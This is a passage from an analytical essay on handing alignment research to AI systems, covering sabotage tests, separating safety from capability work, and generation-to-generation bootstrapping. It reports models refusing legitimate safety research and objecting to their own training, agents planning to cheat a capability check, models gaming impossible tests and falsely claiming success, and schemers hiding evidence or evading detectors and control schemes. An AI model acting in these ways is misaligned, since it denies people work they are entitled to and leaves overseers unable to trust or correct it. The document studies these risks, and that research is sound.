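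The three projects are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that the impressive results at Anthropic depended partly on having a score that was hard to raise without doing the work. Most alignment problems have no such score. The backdoor project also shows that agents can sometimes improve a poor measure themselves, at least when they have no incentive to exploit it.

### Models that refuse safety research

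An automated researcher also has to be willing to do the research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They placed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage, meaning deliberately poor work on safety.

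The study found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did. In some refusals, the models objected to the aim of the research, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing. They also objected to changing production models without proper human approval, and sometimes stated that an AI should not take part in its own training.

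That last reason seems directly relevant to AI that improves itself, but it did not explain how often the models refused. When Souly and colleagues repeated the scenarios with a different model as the subject of the research, the overall refusal rate stayed about the same. The rate fell substantially when they replaced the safety aims with ordinary ones, such as making a model better at mathematics. A model's stated reason for refusing may therefore not be the main cause.

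The simulated setting makes the refusal rates hard to apply to real laboratories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and simulated the tools, with instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task sound worrying. When the tested models could reason before answering, they also sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. However, Souly and colleagues also saw two refusals in their own work, including one in which Sonnet 4.5 would not help format text for the study.

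A refusal slows research, but people can see it and give the task to someone else. Sabotage would be more dangerous because it could pass for honest work. Souly and colleagues caution that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will notice.

### What people still supplied

In all of these projects, people chose the problem and decided what would count as success, at least at the start.

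| Project | What AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Proposed methods, ran experiments and analysed results | The datasets, the score, vague starting directions and tests on new tasks |
| Ten alignment failures | Searched the literature, then designed and tested training methods | The failures, the benchmarks, the rules and the published research |
| Early Opus 4.8 | Created and tested training data | The partly trained model, the training method and the limits on side effects |
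| ReSI | Helped to choose and refine training recipes | The attack and training methods, the repair techniques and the conditions for accepting a new version |
| Arcadia Impact's projects | Ran experiments and, in one project, designed better tests | The tasks, the original scores and the final judgement of the results |
| AI Security Institute's tests | Simulated the workplace and flagged possible sabotage | The scenarios and a review of the flagged cases |

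The cost of an agent-hour excludes much of the human work of preparing tests. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their datasets hard to exploit, and Chen and colleagues validated every benchmark before using it. If agents can produce methods cheaply, designing good tests may become the slowest part of alignment research, as Anthropic expects.

People also corrected the AI's judgements. At the AI Security Institute, a language model flagged some transcripts as sabotage. Souly and colleagues read a sample of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms.

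The evidence is mixed on OpenAI's 2022 assumption that checking alignment research would be much easier than doing it. Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. But at Arcadia Impact, the agents' reports contained so much private jargon that people struggled to follow them, and even a researcher who knew the task well misjudged how a project had gone. Wen and colleagues had a numerical score and could test the methods on new data. Without such tests, people may have to reconstruct much of the research to find out whether it is right.

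## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research

Nearly all the alignment projects that AI systems have carried out aimed to make a model safer, not more capable. If those two goals can be separated, such work falls outside the definitions of recursive self-improvement that require a more capable successor. Researchers already disagree about whether alignment work counts as AI research and development. CSET excludes pure alignment work, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and security research.

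### Intention, measure and effect

The simplest way to separate safety research from capability research is by the researchers' intentions. By this test, a project to reduce deception is safety research, and a project to raise a mathematics score is capability research. Intentions do influence which problems people choose, but outsiders can't easily check them. People also have reasons to misdescribe them, since companies like to appear responsible and some grants are only for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes "safety by association", in which a paper passes as safety research because a safety team wrote it, although the same work would look like an ordinary capability paper under other names. Once a method is public, its inventors' intentions also don't limit how other people use it.

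One of the easier distinctions to check between safety and capability research is the measure that researchers optimise. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do and improves its average performance, while alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do and limit the worst case. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, the failures in the other 0.1% are more informative about its safety than the successes. But in practice alignment researchers often optimise averages too, as the agents in Anthropic's studies did.

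For self-improvement, research's effect on what the next model can do matters most, because a capability feedback loop depends on that effect and not on what anyone intended. This effect is also the hardest to establish, since it may come years later through other people's research. It is a matter of degree, and the essay *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats dual use, the tendency of alignment research to also advance capability, as a ratio between the two kinds of progress.

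The argument against separation has four premises: some safety scores mostly measure general capability, alignment methods have made models more useful, alignment agents can also do capability research, and a safer model can be deployed sooner. If these are right, a company that automates alignment research is also automating part of capability research.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

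Ren and colleagues tested how much safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 capability benchmarks, then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

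| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

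Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

Sometimes the formula for the score causes the problem. The Brier score, for instance, tests whether a model knows how likely it is to be right. If a model gives every answer with confidence c and is right in a share a of cases, its Brier score is

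(a − c)² + a(1 − a),

and lower is better. The first term measures how far its confidence is from its real accuracy. The second depends only on accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, but the more accurate one gets the better score. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and a measure of calibration error alone only 20.1%.

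Later studies suggest that a model's behaviour is less closely tied to its capability than its knowledge is. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability measure. This measure had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 in the smaller group and 0.34 in the larger one. The differences between the two groups may be due to chance, but none of the figures suggests that safety comes automatically with capability.

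Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability differed in safety between developers. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leaking test and more than half on the jailbreak test. The exact shares are unreliable because each developer contributed only a few models, but the differences suggest that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability.

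The correlations show that capability can raise some safety scores, so capability research can be mistaken for safety research if the score is badly chosen. This may be a fair concern about a project that optimises TruthfulQA, but probably not about one that optimises the sycophancy score, because more capable models did worse on it. The correlations also don't show that work on a safety score makes models more capable.

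### Methods that make models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard historical example of a dual-use alignment method. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down, and it later helped turn text predictors into commercial chatbots. In a discussion of *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, one reader argues that RLHF had an impact because it was also economically valuable.

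RLHF was especially likely to improve capabilities because people prefer competent answers, so a model that learns to please them also learns to be competent. Other alignment work is less useful to capability researchers. For example, a lie detector doesn't enable a model to prove harder theorems. It could still make the model more useful as a researcher if it let people discard faked results, but this would be a gain in reliability, and its size would depend on how often the model had been faking them.

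Developers could also require alignment methods to leave capability unchanged. The check in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues rejects methods that cause clear capability losses, but it would accept a method that raised all three capability scores by 20 points. This check makes sense for a developer who wants to keep a model useful. It does not show that the alignment work stayed separate from capability research.

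The winning methods had mixed effects on the models' capabilities. General knowledge stayed level or improved for eight of the ten and mathematics for seven, but instruction-following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. One agent planned to add training examples resembling the instruction-following test and describe them as generic, which the study counted as cheating. The plan was presumably meant to pass the capability check, so an agent with a safety goal had started working on a capability score.

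A two-sided check would reject clear gains as well as clear losses, but it would need larger tests. If two models each answer a share p of n questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.6 and the study's 300 general-knowledge questions, the margin of error is nearly 8 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,600 questions. The full benchmark has 14,042, so there are enough, but using that many would slow down a search through hundreds of methods. Even then, a method could improve coding or research planning without changing the scores on any of the three tests.

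ReSI, the automated system that repeatedly attacks and retrains a model, has a similar one-sided rule that sets no upper limit on capability. Zheng and colleagues also let the system mix in math problems with worked solutions to protect the model's existing skills, which could also improve those skills.

### Agents that can do either kind of research

Most of what an automated alignment researcher does would stay the same if it were scored on something other than safety. If Chen and colleagues replaced their deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks, much the same software could search for ways to make models better at mathematics.

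The forum post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes a similar argument about skills. Current models are poor at weighing evidence, at messy conceptual reasoning and at tasks with no correct answer to check against. These weaknesses hold back alignment research and probably capability research too, so fixing them could speed up both.

A long reply to the post accepts that the effect on capability is probably not zero but expects it to be small. It argues that AI companies already work so hard on general research skills that a safety team would add little, and that some skills are fairly narrow. For example, training models to speak Ainu, a rare language, could make them far better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them much better at debating ethics in English. Training a model on moral philosophy might likewise improve its judgement about what AI should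 value without helping it design a network. The post's author answers that companies could use a technique developed for one narrow skill to bring out many others.

The reply is more convincing about training data on a narrow subject than about a general research agent, which is useful because it has skills that both fields need. But those skills mostly come from ordinary capability work. According to the reply, Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, and such gains come from capability work. For now, alignment research probably gains more from capability research than it contributes to it.

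The same reply raises a greater concern about dangerous skills that companies are not already trying to teach. A safety team might train a model to find flaws in control schemes, the safeguards meant to contain an AI that people don't trust. This skill would contribute little to ordinary AI research, but a misaligned model could use it to escape those safeguards.

### Safer models go to work sooner

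Genewein and colleagues suggest that alignment problems may hold back capability development because developers can't make good use of unsafe systems for automated research. Solving those problems would then remove an obstacle to progress. The essay *when is ai safety research harmful* similarly argues that making a house-cleaning robot safe would make it profitable, since nobody would buy one that occasionally killed babies.

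This is the hardest part of the argument to answer, because it applies even to a method that leaves every capability score unchanged. But it assumes that, without the safety work, the company would have waited to use the model. If the company would have used it anyway, the safety work only makes that use safer.

The effect also depends on what a company gives up to do the safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In the baseline model, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses. Gan also recognises that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

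Suppose, purely for illustration, that computing power spent on safety contributes a fifth as much to capability as the same amount spent on capability directly. The laboratory then has the equivalent of 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 51% of its computing power working on capability. If it doubles the safety share to 10%, the result depends on where the extra 5% comes from:

- Taking it from customers raises the equivalent share to 52%, so capability research goes about 1% faster.
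- Taking it from capability research lowers the equivalent share to 47%, so capability research goes about 4% slower.

The same safety project can speed up capability research in one laboratory and slow it down in another. Whether the project "advances capability" is unclear until someone specifies what would have happened without it.

### Relative speed-up

Safety research might advance capability and still be worthwhile if it advanced safety more. Ren and colleagues call this differential safety progress. Suppose that, at the present pace, the safety research needed for some future model would take S years and the capability research needed to build it would take C years. If AI makes safety research s times faster and capability research c times faster, safety is ready first when

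S/s < C/c.

If the safety work would take 10 years without AI and the model would take 12, safety would be ready two years early. If AI then doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 1.5 times faster, the model would arrive after 6 years and the safety work would be ready after about 6.7, roughly eight months late.

Chan and colleagues fear that safety research will be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method. Their training runs were short, but more serious failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each fix would take far longer to test.

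In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found it unclear whether AI had raised the productivity of safety teams and other teams by different amounts. They recommend that companies compare AI's progress on safety and capability research tasks and ask staff in different teams how much AI speeds up their work. Controlled experiments with people and AI would give better evidence but cost more. Without such data, a company can't know whether its automated alignment research is keeping up with its capability research.

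A favourable ratio of safety gains to capability gains would also leave some risks unaddressed. Governments and other institutions may not adapt faster even if both kinds of research speed up. And the ratio doesn't show whether safety work is part of self-improvement, since a project could help safety far more than capability and still help build a more capable successor.

### Borderline cases

**Weak-to-strong supervision**, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's judgements, is intended as alignment research, but the way it is measured makes it look like capability research. Wen and colleagues use a score called the performance gap recovered, which is calculated entirely from how accurately models do a task. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.97 raises the accuracy of a student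 trained by the teacher from 64.6% to 79.4%. The method adds nothing when developers can train on correct labels, but when nobody can supply them, it might bring out abilities that developers could not otherwise train. A full solution would therefore advance both alignment and capability.

**Fixing reward hacking** can also improve training, because a model that can't get the reward by cheating has to learn the task. Under the reply about narrow skills, making automated graders harder to fool is ordinary capability work. Teaching a model not to exploit a faulty grader is closer to pure alignment work and can even lower capability. The winning method for reward hacking in the August study lowered a capability score by 10 points. But such training still makes an agent's research more reliable.

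**Interpretability** is research into how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. It could expose a hidden objective or show engineers how to design a better network. One of the agents in Wen and colleagues' study looked inside the student model for a pattern that separated true answers from false ones, then used it to choose training examples. This method recovered 93% of the performance gap, so a technique for reading a model also made it more accurate. Interpretability would matter even more under the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires an AI to understand and edit its own algorithm, because an AI good enough at interpretability might gain that understanding.

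Safety evaluations seem the easiest safety work to separate from capability research because they do not change a model by themselves. But developers can train on the behaviour that a test rewards, and a good result can lead to a model being used sooner. How closely a test tracks capability also depends on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, compared with only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can score well.

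### The four cases

- Case A, a researcher using a coding assistant in a safety experiment, is separate from capability research by intention and usually by measure, and it has no effect on the next model unless developers use the result.
- Case B, agents running an alignment project on small models, is separate when the score measures behaviour such as deception, but not when it measures task accuracy, and in both cases the agents could be put to work on capability.
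- Case C, a model writing the data that aligns a stronger successor, is separate by intention and measure but perhaps not by effect, because the successor may become a more reliable researcher or go to work sooner.
- Case D, an AI designing and training a more capable successor with no human involved, is capability research by its effect, even if much of the work along the way is about safety.

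## Whether each generation of AI can align the next

Alignment research can become recursive even if it doesn't make models more capable. In a plan researchers call bootstrapping, people align one model, that model does the research needed to align a slightly stronger one, and the stronger model does the same for its successor. If this works, people never have to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves.

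### An argument by induction

The plan resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which establishes that something is true of every whole number by showing that it is true of the first and that, if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes bootstrapping in much the same way. The process starts with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. Each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. Agent N and human researchers then gather the evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming either, and Agent N+1 joins the work on Agent N+2.

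However, the induction requires more than each agent not scheming. An honest agent could still do research that nobody can judge, and then its findings about its successor would be worth little. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add the condition that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, people must also estimate whether they can evaluate that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

AI assistance becomes recursive when the AI produced by one round of safety research does the next round. A coding assistant in a safety experiment (case A) doesn't produce the AI that does the next round, and neither do agents that repair small models (case B). When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 (case C), it completed roughly one step of this process, and the experiment ended there.

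Agent N's alignment research gives people a reason to trust and use Agent N+1. Agent N+1 is more capable than Agent N because of more computing power, better data or better algorithms, and it would be about as capable if nobody had studied its alignment. Bootstrapping alone therefore doesn't meet a definition of recursive self-improvement that requires a model to make its successor more capable, although a company would probably use the same models for both alignment and capabilities research.

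Trust is also different from control. Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked the plan as people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a whole government. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer replied that the people at the start of the chain would indeed be unable to control the systems at the end, and would be relying on each system having had good grounds to trust the one it built.

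Clymer gave a more concrete version in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. Developers start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask these agents to build a system that developers can trust with 24-month tasks, then ask that system to build a better one. The process can start only if building the 24-month system is itself a 12-month task. Clymer suggested two ways for the weaker agents to supervise the stronger one. Many weaker agents could work together to grade it, or they could test it on problems from historical data, such as old forecasting questions, and withhold the answers.

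Logicians have studied an idealised form of this step. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on "tiling agents", which examines how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in some formal system. To approve a successor that reasons in the same system, it would have to prove that whatever the system proves is true, and no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove that about itself. The agent can vouch for a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Language models don't act on proofs, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them directly, and their developers have to rely on evidence instead.

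### Leike's minimal version

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the least demanding form of the plan, which is to build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. The title of his proposal, *Alignment MVP*, refers to a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

Such a system does not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it can work faster and try more things in parallel. It does not need access to the open internet, and it does not have to reveal everything it knows as long as some of what it reveals is useful. Leike assumed, as OpenAI's plan did later that year, that judging research is easier than producing it, so people could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. He added that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt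 good proposals from human researchers either.

That last point is fair, but the two situations still aren't equally safe, because people who can't tell good proposals from bad ones are in more danger with a million persuasive proposals than with ten.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, had about the same goal in January 2026. *Alignment is not solved* describes it as building a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike had become more optimistic because automated audits showed large improvements over six months of 2025. In one category, agentic misalignment, Anthropic's rate fell to essentially zero after the company added some fairly simple training data.

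Leike also wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since they could read and understand what their models produced. Anthropic had made little progress on difficult tasks without clear success criteria, despite spending much of 2025 on the problem. Leike suggests avoiding such tasks where possible. Researchers can turn parts of alignment into tasks that can be scored, as they did with weak-to-strong supervision, or let models try many things and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Repetition protects against chance results, but a model that misinterprets an experiment once may well misinterpret every repetition.

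### Which research people can judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His standard is AI that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this standard, so building AI that meets it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could therefore build the research AI first and then have its help with the rest.

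This argument shows that bootstrapping is at least as feasible as working without AI, but not that either is feasible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Clymer was answering, think that a human-level AI could not solve alignment, and that nobody could trust a smarter one until alignment was solved. Clymer replies that an agent that could be trusted with one-year research tasks would be enough, especially with thousands of copies. So they disagree largely about whether a model that follows instructions on tasks of that length would be trustworthy by default, which nobody has tested.

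Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that made it. A reader with a new textbook on string theory could check its equations, or could find out whether its authors are competent physicists who tried to get things right. People normally do both. They usually have good evidence that a human colleague is making an honest effort, but they may not have such evidence for an AI. Without it, they must either check the output more thoroughly or learn more about the AI, for instance by studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't.

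How well people can check an AI's research depends on the kind of research. Work is easiest to judge when the goal is to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to interpret results and choose experiments, but wrong interpretations tend to lead to predictions that fail. Carlsmith puts much alignment research in this group and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual research is harder to check because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes identifying new threats, clarifying what agency is, and planning for systems that don't exist yet. Experts in similar fields, such as philosophy and futurism, keep disagreeing for a very long time.

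Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve the tools for judging conceptual research. Thousands of automated researchers could test ways of supervising AI, look for hidden goals inside networks, and study when models begin to deceive. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trusted researcher without needing major conceptual advances that they cannot test. If the available models might be scheming, Carlsmith would use them only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until that work produced a way to rule out scheming.

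However, some of the conceptual work has to be done before trusting even the first automated researcher, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and Bowkis and colleagues describe combining such evidence as a particularly important task that people judge badly.

### Errors without sabotage

Bootstrapping could fail because Agent 0 is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developers at least know that they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that honest agents and careful people could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

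Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which must be calibrated and show a low risk of scheming. Producing it involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

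Alignment research contains many such judgements because researchers can't measure their real target. A capability researcher can train a model and run a benchmark, but an alignment researcher can't give an agent the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and then judge what these imply about the agent's behaviour when the stakes are real.

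Human scientists make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. They could correct this error because they could keep testing the idea at little risk. In alignment, an error might lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

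There are several reasons to expect AI's errors to be harder to find than people's. The most important is probably that developers train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model's research contains 100 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every error that reviewers catch, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. Reviewers would then find 18 errors instead of 100, but the number they miss would fall only from 100 to 82. The research would therefore seem to have improved much more than it had.

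AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later agents might rely on concepts that people can't follow, or produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

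Models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch this easily because they know the tasks are impossible. These results are weaker evidence about subtle errors in alignment research, where nobody knows the correct answers in advance, but they suggest that models don't reliably admit failure when a task is too hard for them.

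### Ten papers and one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if the result of every paper it relies on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and that all ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the error undermines the evidence in all ten papers.

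Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before reading the papers, the developers put the chance of scheming at 20%. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If each paper halves the odds and the papers are independent, the odds become

0.25 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.00024,

which is a probability of about 0.02%. If all ten papers rest on one shared assumption and are really ten versions of the same evidence, they halve the odds only once. The odds are then 0.125, and the probability of scheming is about 11%, more than 450 times as high.

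Real cases will usually lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong. If it is right, a scheming agent has a one-in-two chance of passing each paper's test, independently of the others. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every time. An agent that isn't scheming always passes. After ten good results, the odds of scheming are

0.25 × (0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025,

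or a probability of about 2.5%. A thousand more papers of the same kind would bring it down only to about 2.4%. To go lower, the developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption, or a reason to be more confident in it.

Researchers may not know that their papers share an assumption. Agents built from the same model share parameters and training data, human reviewers share biases, and a whole field can share a method. Comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal the connection. If someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, no two of these three facts are related, but any two determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

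A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field that runs on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. The reader adds that researchers make small judgements throughout their work, such as what to plot and which odd result to mention, so people can't just pick out the difficult judgements and check those.

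Developers could ask an agent to choose a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine, but they would be trusting the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Safety engineers in other fields sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which helps with the connections they know about.

### Ten generations

Errors can also build up along the chain. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, and the chances are independent, the probability that all ten steps succeed is

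0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

To be 95% sure that a chain of ten models will hold, developers would need each step to be about 99.5% reliable. An assessment that seems reassuring for one model may therefore be far too weak for a plan that depends on all ten.

But the 60% depends on assuming that any failure is permanent and that every step carries the same risk, independent of the others. The table shows the chance that the tenth successor is aligned under other assumptions. Each case starts with an aligned model and a 5% risk at the first step.

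| Assumption | Tenth successor aligned |
|---|---|
| No repairs, and the same risk at every step | 60% |
| Each generation has a 20% chance of repairing an earlier failure | 81% |
| Each generation has a 50% chance of repairing an earlier failure | 91% |
| No repairs, but the risk halves at every step | 90% |
| No repairs, and the risk rises by one percentage point at every step | 37% |
| One method either works at every step or fails at every step | 95% |

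The last row shows that shared causes, which make ten papers weaker evidence than they seem, can also make a chain of steps less likely to fail. If one method is responsible for every step, its success at one step is a reason to expect success at the others.

Clymer expects a partly aligned system to try to make its successor follow instructions better than it does itself, so small errors shrink over time. He calls this a "basin of instruction following", like a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom. Different copies might also drift in different ways and notice each other's faults. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) criticises a similar idea about AI systems that accept correction. It traces the idea's appeal to ordinary engineering, in which people build bad versions, watch them break and try again, a process that depends on seeing the failures.

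How likely a model is to help correct a fault in its successor depends on the fault. A model with a slight tendency to flatter could still help build a less flattering successor. A scheming model would have a reason to pass on its goals and hide the evidence, so the chance that it would help correct this fault could be close to zero.

Developers who find a scheming model must still decide what to do about it. If they train it until their detector stops flagging it, they may only teach it to hide its scheming better. Some commentators on Clymer's proposal suggest discarding the model, training a new one in a different way, and using the detector only to accept or reject the result. Suppose the detector catches 90% of scheming models and never flags an honest one. If half of all training runs produce a schemer, a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being a schemer. If 99% of runs do,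 the chance is about 91%. Rejecting flagged models is safer than training against the detector, but it works well only if the training method already produces honest models fairly often.

An October 2026 experiment shows that drift can happen in small, harmless-looking steps. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang repeatedly trained models on their own answers. In each round, the model acted as a teacher after seeing an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". It then learned to match the teacher's answers without the cue, and the updated model became the next teacher. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the original models had refused or answered safely.

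Phi-4's compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 97%. Both models had 14 billion parameters. Their performance in mathematics and instruction-following held up. The effect was stronger in larger models. It also appeared, though less strongly, when a simulated user praised the model's refusals. Harmless prompts caused it when the researchers had selected them for that purpose, but not when they were random.

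These figures come from the point in training when each model was near its worst, and the rounds were small training updates with no alignment research between them. A simple test of refusals after each round would have revealed the problem, while a test of capabilities would have missed it. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to check every step, but it is weak evidence about chains in which every step is checked. Checks also have limits, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that AI-written training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

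### What the proposed remedies lack

Yudkowsky objected to Clymer that a model learns the faults of the people who grade it. Suppose a foundation wrongly believes that advanced AI is far off, and its judges give every essay prize to the most reassuring entry. An AI trained on their verdicts will learn to reassure them, even if the foundation wants to know where it is wrong. Training on human approval is therefore not enough on its own for tasks that people judge badly.

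One alternative is to train models on easier tasks and hope that the skill or honesty carries over. Clymer expects early automated researchers to learn mainly from problems with checkable answers. There is some evidence that training carries over, since models trained to follow instructions in English question-answering have also followed them in other languages and in programming. A developer might similarly train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it becomes good at designing new ones.

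Checking whether the skill carried over requires people to tell a good honesty test from a bad one, and if they could do that, they could train the model on it directly. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model that predicts their results perfectly has learned to predict the results of bad tests. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises, which doesn't exist yet, or a better way to judge the difficult task.

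Scalable oversight aims to use AI to strengthen human judgement. In debate, two AIs argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one crucial point. Other methods break a large question into smaller ones and combine the answers. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can scale indefinitely, since a large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the work. But the first automated researchers only have to match top human experts, and supervising them should be much easier than supervising a superintelligence.

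These methods also have a specific weakness in safety assessments. Experts still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Debate works best on a series of deductions, where one faulty step refutes the conclusion. It has no good procedure for weighing ten papers that might share an assumption, so people could judge every small question correctly and still combine the answers into the wrong overall estimate.

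Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will improve both approaches. Researchers could start with tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and see which methods help the non-experts reach the right answer. They could also give agents the notes from research projects that finished after the agents' training cutoff, then compare the agents' conclusions with what the projects found. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, which people would have time to check. A separate agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it.

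All these experiments require a right answer that somebody already knows. They can show that a method helps a novice judge an expert, but developers would still have to decide whether it would help an expert judge an AI that is better at the subject than any person. That decision is itself hard to supervise, and developers would have to make it before they had seen the method fail.

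## Arguments for and against handing alignment research to AI

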